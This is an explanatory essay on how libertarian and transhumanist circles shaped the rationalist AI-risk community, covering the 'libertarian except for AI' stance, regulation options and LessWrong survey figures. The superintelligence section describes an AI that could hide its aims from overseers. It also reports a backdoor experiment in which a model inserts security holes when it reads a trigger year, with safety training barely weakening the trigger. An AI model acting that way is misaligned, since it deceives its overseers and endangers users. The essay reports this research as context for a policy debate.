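# Libertarian roots of the rationalist AI-risk community and the "libertarian except for AI" stance

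## What the libertarian exception for AI is

The AI exception, also called "libertarian except for AI", is the position of people who oppose most regulation but support strong state limits on advanced AI. Libertarianism is the view that the state should do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. Some of the people who ask governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI hold this position. They think governments regulate medicines, housing and nuclear power far too much, because drug regulators cause deaths by delaying treatments, planning rules make homes scarce and expensive, and reactor safety rules kept countries burning coal.

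The best-known defenders of the exception are rationalists, members of the community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Rationalists write about how to reason well under uncertainty, and some were arguing about the dangers of AI long before newspapers covered the subject. Effective altruism (EA) is a related movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many people belong to both, and EA donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, but people can belong to either group without sharing the other's beliefs or holding any particular politics.

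### Three people who hold it

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", a label that combines "liberal" and "libertarian" and refers to the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. As a child he read the humorist P. J. O'Rourke on how every tax is ultimately enforced with a gun, and he concluded that government is violence. He still thinks that a product which endangers only willing and informed customers is, by strong default, a matter between them and the company. But he writes of superintelligence, "There ought to be a law!" He acknowledges that this is a call for force and says it would be beneath him to pretend otherwise.

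The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz founded a think tank, Balsa Research, to change American policy on domestic shipping, environmental review and housing supply, where he thinks existing rules do serious harm. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview with the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said of AI development, "I'd be really happy if everyone did decide to pause." He put the chance of that happening within six months at close to zero, and he had not joined the campaign group Pause AI, for what he called practical reasons.

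In 2023, the LessWrong author RobertM wrote a post for readers who could not see why people suspicious of government were asking it to regulate AI. RobertM claimed to be one of these libertarians and to know several others. The post argued that regulation tends to slow a technology down, which is normally regulation's main drawback but becomes its main benefit if the technology may kill everyone.

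### The worry about superintelligence

All three statements reflect a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers build a modern AI by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, rather than by writing the system line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky argues that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on one much cleverer than its overseers, and that such a system could conceal its aims until nobody could stop it, so engineers would not get the repeated attempts they get with bridges or aircraft. This would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's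 prospects. Mowshowitz discussed an experiment relevant to concealment with 80,000 Hours. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model to write sound code when it read that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it read 2024. By his rough figures, the holes rose from about 3% of cases to 50%, and ordinary safety training hardly weakened the trigger. Because the researchers planted the trigger themselves, the experiment is evidence that training can miss a hidden behaviour, but much weaker evidence that one would arise unplanned. People in this debate use p(doom) to mean their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

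### Two reasons for distrusting the state

Libertarians who agree about nearly every law can disagree about why. A consequentialist libertarian opposes most state intervention because it usually does more harm than good, while a deontological libertarian opposes it because it violates individual rights, whatever its results. If someone proved that the approval process for new drugs prevents more deaths than it causes, the consequentialist would have to drop the objection to it, but the deontologist would still hold that adults have a right to take unapproved drugs.

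Consequentialist libertarians can easily justify an exception for AI. Their opposition to regulation is a generalisation from experience, mostly with technologies whose benefits far outweighed the harm from accidents, and it may not hold for a technology that could end humanity. The remaining questions are factual ones about how likely the catastrophe is and whether the proposed rule would make it less likely. A consequentialist with a low p(doom), or with a very low opinion of the officials who would write the rule, can accept the form of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

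A deontological libertarian has to justify limits on AI by appealing to other people's rights, not to the size of the benefit. The argument is that a company building a superintelligence exposes people to a risk of death they never agreed to, so a limit on AI would resemble a law against assault. The difficulty is deciding how much risk justifies a ban, since driving a car also exposes strangers to some risk and few libertarians would ban it. Yudkowsky uses both deontological and consequentialist arguments. His default rule about informed customers is based on consent, while his case for a worldwide treaty depends on what would happen without one.

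### What governments could do

"Regulating AI" covers measures that differ enormously in how much power they give the state. Free-market commentators discuss much the same options as everyone else. In *Tech Panic, Then and Now*, an AdamSmithWorks podcast episode, Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, discusses transparency mandates, liability, preclearance and pauses. The main forms are these four and an international ban.

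- Reporting duties oblige developers to disclose what they are building and how they manage its risks. The company still decides what to build. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is of this kind. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, New York has copied it, legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois have taken up similar bills, and Republicans in Congress want a federal override of such state laws.
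- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the harm has happened. Courts do the work and no agency has to approve anything, which suits a libertarian taste. Against extinction it has an obvious gap, since nobody would be left to sue.
- Licensing, or preclearance, requires a company to get permission before it builds or releases a system. The usual model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. The libertarian magazine Reason gave its answer to that idea in a headline, *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*.
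- A pause is an enforced halt, national or international, to the training of AI systems above some level of capability or compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- An international ban prohibits the most advanced development everywhere, with no date for its end.

Some bills do not fit a single category. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz described California's SB 1047 of 2024 as a bill to make the companies behind the largest models take steps to guarantee the models' safety before release. This would have required much more than reporting, but not a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

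Mowshowitz wants people to talk about a pause now, long before any government would impose one, because governments in a hurry reach for blunt measures that somebody has already worked out. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a public frightened enough to accept a pause would presumably also accept something less drastic, such as moving the AI companies' researchers over to alignment. Mowshowitz answered that nobody can assemble the people, ideas and computing power for such a programme in the middle of a crisis, and that he did not expect a government to manage it. His exception for AI therefore draws on a low opinion of the state's competence, which here counts in favour of the cruder and more drastic rule.

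In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of all large computer clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. His 2026 essay describes a treaty that would confine the specialised chips to a limited number of datacentres and let them run only under international supervision. He argues that the treaty has to be worldwide because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too, and because closing 5% of the industry would slightly delay the same outcome rather than save 5% of the victims. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), by his MIRI colleague Scher, proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher concedes that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous AI work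 from harmless work.

Whichever form a government chooses, it must also decide whom the rule binds. This matters to a libertarian because a loose definition turns a narrow exception into a broad one. In *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, defends compute thresholds as an imperfect but robust and very simple proxy for what a model can do. It also warns that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendlier to markets but often cover far more. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) are less confident in thresholds. They argue that a model's risks also depend on the software around it and the computing power spent on running it, so a legal definition based on training compute may soon be out of date. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems.

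The AI exception, as defined above, belongs at the strong end of this range. Somebody who accepts only reporting duties has made a small concession. The Foundation for American Innovation takes a middle position, holding that one can doubt that most AI regulation is useful and still favour oversight of the leading laboratories. Distrust of the state does not lead everyone towards the exception. Dean Ball, a policy writer who says he thinks with classical liberalism and loves with conservatism, writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he opposes almost all AI regulation. He is also among the commentators who would bar American states from passing their own AI laws and wait for a uniform federal rule. A writer in Lawfare (2025), a legal commentary site, replied that, as matters stood in June 2025, shutting out the states would produce worse regulation of AI safety.

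### How common the position is

Nobody has counted the people who hold the exception. RobertM's impression, offered in 2023 with a warning about its wide margin of error, was that libertarians are probably a minority of those who seek regulation because of existential risk. RobertM sorted the advocates into three groups:

- non-libertarians, probably the largest group, among them most of the people RobertM knew in policy and public communication, who were liberal, apolitical or hard to label;
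- libertarians, who more often did technical work and took up policy on the side;
- Yudkowsky, in a group of his own because he was asking for one specific thing, a global moratorium on training runs above a certain size, and because people so often misreported it.

This is one participant's view of an acquaintance, and someone in Washington would see it differently from someone in a Californian research office. Surveys of the blogs' readers give firmer figures on political labels, but those labels don't show what readers think about AI law.

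RobertM also noticed that the libertarian advocates of AI regulation tended to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances than the other advocates. This pattern could appear even if politics and pessimism were unrelated. People ask for regulation when their fear of AI outweighs their dislike of regulation, so libertarians need a more severe fear than others do, and those who are only moderately worried don't become advocates. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias. It also makes the libertarians who advocate AI limits a poor guide to what libertarians in general believe about AI.

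### Three separate questions

Arguments about the exception often mix three questions that need different evidence. One is the historical question of whether the community that first took AI risk seriously was libertarian. Surveys, mailing lists and old blog posts can settle much of that, but the answer doesn't show whether the fear of AI is justified.

Another question is whether the libertarians in that community changed their minds. A person can hold the exception without having changed position, if they always thought the state should stop anyone from endangering the whole world. Yudkowsky did change his mind, though on a narrower point than critics sometimes suppose. He revised his opinion of the people who would write the law, rather than his view of what law is for. He reports that some politicians have turned out "a lot more sensible" than the angry libertarian literature of his youth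 had led him to expect, but he kept his default rule about willing customers.

Whether the exception is consistent is a question of logic that history and biography cannot answer. Consistency also doesn't show that the position is right, since a consistent position may rest on a false estimate of the danger and an inconsistent one may still recommend the right law. The question of consistency came up after Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, begged Californians not to revive the bill through a ballot proposition, a popular vote on a proposed law, because nothing was so bad that they had to resort to one. A reader replied that people with libertarian sensibilities set aside their distrust of government for AI because the potential catastrophe is so large, and asked why those who dislike ballot propositions should not make an exception too.

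## The libertarian and transhumanist circles that AI-risk thinking came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. In the 1990s its best-organised followers were the Extropians, a mostly libertarian group centred in California. They argued about superintelligence by email more than a decade before LessWrong opened, and several people who later made AI risk a subject of research wrote to their mailing list. Writers who trace the fear of AI to libertarianism usually have this history in mind, and they are right about the personal connections. But most Extropians dismissed warnings of technological catastrophe, and the transhumanists who included that danger in their founding documents belonged to a separate association with no official political position.

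### The Extropians

Max More, who founded the Extropian movement, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and chose his new surname to remind himself always to improve. In *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper the Observer, McClellan (1995) describes how More discovered libertarianism, science fiction and life extension in his youth and saw each as a way to escape limits. As a student at Oxford, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes its customers after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles to take a doctorate in philosophy, and there he and a friend, Tom Morrow, launched a magazine called Extropy, their word for the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew some of the group, writes in *The Extropian Creed* that they printed 50 copies of the first issue in 1988.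 A mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's office was an upstairs room in More's apartment. In 1995 the institute had about 360 paying members, and another 500 people followed the list.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five principles that Extropians shared: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, an idea More took largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, arises from many people's separate choices without anyone designing it. Market prices are the usual example. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises and manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know why the price rose. More concluded that no group of experts could gather as much information as prices carry, so experts should not direct an economy. He also thought society was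 evolving away from democracy, towards a system in which independent people share power and the market coordinates their plans.

More had already applied this idea to dangerous inventions. In his essay *Order Without Orderers*, which Extropy published in 1991, he wrote that transhumanists wanted powerful technologies that would change society enormously, and that they therefore had to think about constraints on their own goals. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as a constraint on planners, including transhumanist ones, and did not ask the state to restrain inventors.

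In August 1996 More wrote to the list that governments result from a kind of spontaneous process but are not themselves spontaneous orders, because such a process can produce things hostile to spontaneous order. Sarah Marr, another member, asked whether he was defining the term to cover only what Extropians found desirable. Her question exposes a weakness in the principle of spontaneous order, because if nobody designed the modern state, Hayek's respect for undesigned institutions might extend to some of its regulators.

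Even for pollution, More preferred property rights to regulation. Pollution is the standard example of an externality, a cost or benefit to people who did not agree to the activity that causes it. More told McClellan that anybody can pollute the air and oceans without paying, and that private owners would use them more sensibly.

### Quarrels over medical regulators

The Extropians had a personal stake in drug regulation. They wanted to live for centuries and many of them experimented on themselves, so an official who could forbid a treatment could keep them from their main goal. Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who had left the Soviet Union illegally, took drugs that he believed sharpened his mind, and he was outraged that any government claimed the right to stop him. More's principles commit Extropians to resist anyone who uses "the institutionalized coercion of the State"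 to impose judgments about the safety and effectiveness of self-experimentation, the same two qualities the FDA requires a drug company to prove.

More rejected coercion for a person's own protection, as Yudkowsky still does by default for informed customers. But More also rejected coercion for the supposed good of the whole. Read literally, his text rules out the AI exception, unless building a dangerous machine itself counts as coercion.

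Members of the list disagreed about the FDA. In June 2000 Daniel Ust wanted to abolish government bodies that control drug approval, such as the FDA. Delaney (2000), in *FDA (ZOG) vs. COG*, replied that the agency was a mess and needed radical reform, but that he saw no evidence for abolishing it without a replacement. He also argued that companies selling food supplements exaggerate their products' benefits and portray all regulation as bad. In his account, customers come to believe that the FDA threatens their lives and lobby on the companies' behalf. The agency then becomes more defensive and behaves more stupidly, which makes it easier to stir up more hostility, and money goes to pills that barely lengthen life instead of to research that might. Delaney thought libertarians would do more good by fighting the restrictions on stem-cell research.

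In a 1997 post to the list, in a thread headed "Freedom or death?", one member allowed that principles and self-government might have to be given up in emergencies, or "lifeboat scenarios", but warned that anyone who declares such an emergency risks persuading other people who are mistaken. Critics of the AI exception still make this objection.

### Superintelligence on the mailing list

The idea of superintelligence predates the Extropians. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the first clear statement of it to the statistician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in a 1993 paper on what he called the technological singularity, predicting that people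 would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Extropians' mailing list gave people who took this seriously a place to argue about it every day. Its archive, which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes searchable, holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 writers over roughly eight years.

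Besides Yudkowsky, those writers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Wei Dai, Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, who all worked on digital money before Bitcoin, also wrote to the list. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* counts four articles by Szabo and two by Finney in the magazine.

In November 1996 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who was then seventeen, argued on the list about how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Hanson wrote that it depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. If it becomes harder fast enough, each generation of smarter beings will take longer than the last to produce the next, and "we know far too little to say that this isn't the case." Yudkowsky (1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*) answered that faster computers alone were enough to cause an explosion. He reasoned that computer power doubles every two years while people do the research,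 but once the researchers are computers as capable as people, every doubling also doubles the speed at which they think. The first doubling then takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so he concluded that "computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence."

Yudkowsky's sum is correct, but it doesn't answer Hanson because it assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of thinking, which was the point in dispute. If each doubling instead needs twice as much thinking as the one before, the faster thinking only makes up for the harder problem, every doubling still takes two calendar years, and no explosion follows. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down.

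For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week debate open to anyone on the list followed. In it, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his estimates of very fast growth were based on, if not an analogy with earlier kinds of growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. That answer carries little weight, because nobody has built the system.

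The speed matters to AI risk because a sudden jump would leave people no time to correct a mistake, but the Extropians seldom drew that conclusion. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reports that they occasionally discussed catastrophic consequences of new technology but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth the risk. More's 1996 principles condemn environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions", though they also favour careful development of powerful technologies. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom the group admired, expected robots to leave humanity behind like the second stage of a rocket. That forecast frightens people today, but it did not frighten Moravec, who told the critic Mark Dery that it made the social effects of robots largely irrelevant. Yudkowsky was impatient for the change, and in *The Plan to Singularity*, his outline of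 how to bring it about, he wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real.

### From the list to LessWrong

Yudkowsky soon set up a mailing list of his own for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Goertzel records that discussions there led to the Singularity Institute, which began in July 2000. Its purpose was to build a "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code to become steadily smarter. Yudkowsky also ran a list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling a vision of the future is. The institute turned from building such a program to studying how to make one safe, and in 2013 it took the name MIRI.

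Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was one of the institute's early donors in the 2000s. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* mentions that funding in its headline and reports that Thiel had since described the modern Antichrist as "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Thiel thought Yudkowsky's early project was worth backing, but his gifts don't show that the institute shared his politics, and they didn't commit him to Yudkowsky's later view of governments. By contrast, More recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students started his own institute with no money, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

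In 2006 Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people reason badly. Yudkowsky became its other main writer, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, sponsored it. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all been on the old list. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on the blog about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. Many of its first readers came from Overcoming Bias, SL4 and the Extropians.

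Overcoming Bias also brought Yudkowsky's readers close to a group of economics bloggers at George Mason. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok write Marginal Revolution, and Bryan Caplan wrote for many years at EconLog. Their department is a centre of public choice, the branch of economics that explains government action by the incentives of voters, politicians and officials. Public-choice economists expect a drug regulator to be too cautious, because newspapers blame it for a drug that kills people but rarely notice the people who die waiting for a drug that works. The Extropians had objected to the FDA mainly because it interfered with them. The economists also explained why even a well-meaning agency would keep making the same mistake. Decades later, readers of Astral Codex Ten were still arguing over whether to abolish the FDA.

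Hanson also carried the idea of prediction markets from the extropians to the rationalists, who adopted it with enthusiasm. In the 1990s McClellan found him writing about it in Extropy under the name "ideas futures." Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies about a 30% chance of the event, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. This applies More's view of prices to questions of fact, producing a forecast from scattered knowledge without a committee of experts.

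The habit of weighing a small chance of an enormous loss came less clearly from libertarians. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability, so by this measure a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue that superintelligence and molecular manufacturing would deserve serious attention because of their extreme impact, even if they were quite unlikely to arrive soon. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, also reason this way, and the method later became central to effective altruism.

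*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans 2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI back to this one mailing list. The link to rationalism is direct and well documented, since Yudkowsky and Hanson both took part in the list. The claim about effective altruism is much weaker, because the movement also grew from moral philosophy at Oxford and from Peter Singer's ideas about giving to the poor. Even on AI, the Extropians passed on arguments that Good and Vinge had made elsewhere.

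### Transhumanists who were not libertarians

Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and one that universities would take more seriously than the Extropians. More himself contributed to its founding documents. Hughes, a sociologist who became the association's secretary, calls its politics liberal democratic. He says the Extropians' response to it was tense at first, although their institute later affiliated with it.

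Unlike the Extropians, the WTA's founders took an interest in catastrophe. In the Transhumanist Declaration they wrote that it would be tragic if intelligent life became extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies." They called for forums to debate what to do, and for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. In an accompanying FAQ, they discussed a duty to foresee such disasters and shape public policy to prevent them. They also said that a society troubled by unequal access to new technology should redistribute more wealth through taxes and public services. But they still wrote in the Declaration that being open to new technology offers a better chance of benefiting from it than trying to ban it.

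Among organised transhumanists, the clearest early statement that technology might end intelligent life, and that public policy should help prevent this, came from a group founded partly to escape libertarian dominance. This weakens the claim that concern about AI risk began as a libertarian idea. Bostrom, who helped write the statement, later published some of the most influential academic work on existential risk. But he had also regularly read and posted on the Extropians' list, so the two branches were closely connected.

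Hughes wanted to go further than the WTA and proposed what he called democratic transhumanism, which would use democratic government to make the new technologies safe and available to everyone. He looked for predecessors on the left, including the novelist H. G. Wells, who hoped for a socialist world government, and the futurist FM-2030, who wanted machines to take over work and citizens to vote electronically on everything. By his own account, Hughes had no movement behind him in 2002. He also disliked the Extropians' politics, so his portrait of them is an opponent's. *Cosmos politanism*, a study of transhumanist ideas of world order since the First World War, describes a similar variety of projects, ranging from a Marxist world state to a global market with no state.

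The Extropians changed their principles as well. In October 1998 More (1998) told the list that he still thought markets were usually the best arrangement but no longer wanted to make them an essential part of the principles. He even wanted the principles to be compatible with a moneyless system, if somebody could make one work. Ten days later he announced a draft that replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle of opposing authoritarian control and favouring the rule of law. Hughes dates the revision to 2000, when More published a fuller commentary, and adds that most people on the list remained staunch libertarians.

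### What transhumanists told pollsters

Hughes had a poll to support that. Of the Extropian list participants who answered it in February and March 2002, 56% chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 15% chose other unconventional positions, most of which favoured a minimal state. More than 80% were men and more than half were under thirty. Respondents were self-selected, and the libertarian share may have been different in 1996, when Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing. Still, the result fits what Goertzel and McClellan saw, though more than a quarter of respondents were outside the libertarian and minimal-state camps.

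Later surveys found a much wider spread, though they questioned different people. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank founded in 2004, published a survey in 2012 in which respondents were 32.7% liberal, 27.4% libertarian, 16.9% socialist, 15.6% moderate and 4.2% Marxist. A year later more than 400 readers answered another IEET survey, and 48% of them called themselves "technoprogressive", a label invented in opposition to libertarian transhumanism. Almost all of these also chose a label associated with the left. IEET's readers probably leaned left, just as the Extropians' list attracted libertarians, so neither set of figures represents transhumanists in general. Together they show that libertarians were common among transhumanists, but that transhumanism does not require libertarian politics.

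### Why these circles took up AI risk early

People worry about superintelligence only if they think it is possible, and transhumanists were unusually willing to think so. In the 2002 poll, the average respondent expected the next event to reshape humanity's future in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. But this belief did not depend on libertarian politics. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* reports that 58% of the radical leftists in its survey supported singularitarianism, against 45% of everyone else. Hughes had suggested that the Singularity attracted libertarians because it would transform the world without any collective action. The IEET article suggests that it attracts the revolutionary left because that tradition has long hoped for a sudden break with the existing order. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could explain why the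 Singularity appeals to almost anybody, so they are poor evidence for a special tie to libertarianism.

Expecting technology to cause upheaval also doesn't necessarily make people fear it. In the WTA's third survey of its members, which Reynolds (2008) discussed with some alarm in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change in society by 2040, yet they belonged to an organisation that promoted such technologies.

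Tolerance for unpopular ideas is a better explanation. More told McClellan that Extropian ideas needed no new physics, and that "we follow chains of thinking" further than most people would. People who had paid to have their bodies frozen and wanted to privatise the air were unlikely to be embarrassed by an argument about machines taking over the world. Such a group will consider many bad ideas as well as a few important ones. The Extropians were less tolerant of dissent from their politics. Hughes describes vituperative attacks on members who disagreed, and some women left because of the hyper-masculine style of argument.

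The effect of economic thinking is harder to judge, because it gave people reasons both to worry about AI and not to. It did more to shape how members of these circles argued about AI than to make them fear it. It taught people to compare costs and probabilities instead of dismissing unlikely disasters. But Hanson, the most accomplished economist in the group, doubted that an intelligence explosion would be fast. Julian Simon, the economist on the Extropians' reading list with the most to say about disasters, argued that human ingenuity overcomes shortages and that forecasts of environmental ruin are usually wrong. A reader who applied Simon's lesson to AI would have worried less.

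Much of the rest was probably chance. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, remarked in 1994 that the Extropians were better organised than other transhumanists, which biased transhumanists on the internet towards the libertarian version. Someone who wanted to discuss machine intelligence by email in the mid-1990s was therefore likely to end up among libertarians, whatever their own views. Bostrom recalls that the Extropians' mailing list was a meeting place for people who liked futuristic ideas but "were not necessarily joiners", and he names Hanson and Finney among its more thoughtful regulars.

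Yudkowsky is also a major link between the list and LessWrong. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky attributed his libertarianism partly to his childhood. He said his parents' loving attempts to manage his life harmed him because they did not understand him, and that he recovered only when they let him take charge. He thought governments fail their citizens in a similar way, most of all at the frontier of technology.

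## What community surveys show about political views

Between a quarter and a third of the people who answer LessWrong's surveys call themselves libertarians. Liberals, social democrats and socialists together usually outnumber them by about two to one. LessWrong's readership is therefore politically broader than the Extropians' mailing list, where libertarians and anarchists were a majority in Hughes's poll. Libertarians are still much more common on LessWrong than among effective altruists, about 7% of whom call themselves libertarian.

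### The LessWrong surveys

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started the surveys, and according to *The LessWrong Community Census* others have run them since he stopped. A volunteer who writes as Screwtape and helps to run rationalist meetups has organised them since 2022. The surveys had 166 respondents in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. The table gives the political results for five of the years.

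| Year | Respondents | Labels on offer | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat or socialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | Five | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Five | 30.3% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | Longer list, plus a write-in | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| 2023 | 558 | Longer list | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| 2024 | 279 | Longer list | 27.5% | 36.4% | 20.5% |

The five original labels were libertarian, liberal, conservative, socialist and communist. "Social democrat" replaced "socialist" in 2014, and by 2022 respondents could choose either label or newer ones such as anarchist, green and reactionary. The 2012 percentages include people who skipped the question in the total, while those from 2022 onwards leave them out. Leaving them out in 2012 as well would raise the libertarian share only slightly, to 31.1%.

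Few respondents call themselves conservative: 3% did in 2012, 2% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. The share rose in 2024 because the number of conservatives went from 10 to 13 while the number of respondents fell by half.

In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), Screwtape announced another round, open until about 8 January 2026, with an analysis to follow later that month.

### Why the libertarian share moves

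The wording of the options affects the left-wing labels more than the libertarian one. Alexander asked about politics three times in his 2012 survey. On the usual five-label question, 359 of the 1,155 people who answered (31%) chose libertarian. A second question replaced "liberal" and "socialist" with "progressive" and added "reactionary" and "other", and 278 of 939 (30%) chose libertarian. Liberals and socialists made up 65% of answers to the first question, but only 46% of answers to the second were "progressive", since many people preferred "other".

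Alexander's third question let people describe themselves in their own words, and the libertarians also split into several groups. There were 102 left-libertarians, 91 plain libertarians and 50 anarchists. Another 29 called themselves futarchists, after Robin Hanson's proposal that voters should choose a country's goals and prediction markets should choose the policies. Only 11 called themselves Objectivists, or followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, although one respondent described LessWrong as attracting the sort of people who would have followed her thirty years earlier.

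Libertarians came first in 2022, the only time in these five surveys. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape admitted that he had made an error by letting people who chose "other" on the politics question type in an answer. He suspected that this had split the vote, and he concluded that he had been right when liberals took the lead in 2023 without a write-in option.

The numbers don't support him on this point. Libertarians beat liberals by 56 to 45 in 2022, and only ten people wrote in an answer. Even if all ten had chosen "liberal", libertarians would still have led by one, and several of the ten had written some version of "none". The write-in could have greatly reduced the social democrats' usual share, but it can't explain why libertarians came first.

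Chance is a more plausible explanation, because the 2022 sample was so small. That year 33.9% of 165 answers were libertarian, compared with 25.2% of 493 in 2023. If organisers picked respondents at random, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points in 2022 and 4 in 2023. The true libertarian share could then have been from 27% to 41% in 2022, and from 21% to 29% in 2023.

The margin of error for the year-to-year fall is the square root of the sum of the two years' squared margins, or about 8 points. The libertarian share fell by nearly 9 points, slightly more than chance alone would usually produce. It rose by about 2 points between 2023 and 2024, but the combined margin for those years is nearly 7 points, so the rise is not evidence of a libertarian revival.

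The libertarian share may have declined slightly over the long term. It was 31% in 2012 and 27% (251 of 916 answers) in the 2022 to 2024 surveys combined. The later surveys' longer list of options probably explains some of that gap. In 2023, 4.5% of respondents chose "anarchist", and some of them would have had to choose "libertarian" in 2012.

These margins understate the uncertainty because respondents chose to take the survey after seeing a link and were not picked at random. In 2012 another user counted 1,390 accounts that had written at least ten comments on the site, but only about 600 of the survey's respondents had ever commented. Some of the missing commenters had probably left, but others were active members who never saw the survey. One of Alexander's friends missed it because she spent her time in the site's chat channel.

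The people who answer the surveys are unusually committed users. In 2024, 27% of respondents said they had written a post that reached the front page, which Screwtape did not believe was true of LessWrong's users in general. About 40% had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, the long series of essays on which he built the site, compared with about a quarter in 2012.

If libertarians made up 20% of readers but were one and a half times as likely as other readers to fill in a questionnaire, they would be about 27% of respondents, close to the figures for 2023 and 2024. Surveying ten times as many people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but would not correct this bias. Nobody knows whether libertarians are more or less likely than other readers to respond, so the bias could run in either direction.

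Screwtape also changed how he recruited people between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he got 172 of his 186 responses in the first week. In 2023 he asked rationalist groups and podcasters to spread the word, and about a sixth of respondents came through Discord, a chat service. Nearly two-thirds said they had never taken a LessWrong survey before. Some of the apparent fall in libertarianism could therefore come from the survey reaching different people.

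About half of respondents live in the United States. When Screwtape looked only at the Americans, he found proportionally more social democrats and fewer libertarians than in the whole sample, which surprised him enough that he checked his query for a mistake. The word "liberal" also suggests support for free markets in much of Europe but support for welfare programmes in America. The early surveys reduced this confusion by printing a short description beside each label, but the later ones left the descriptions out.

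### What the label means to those who choose it

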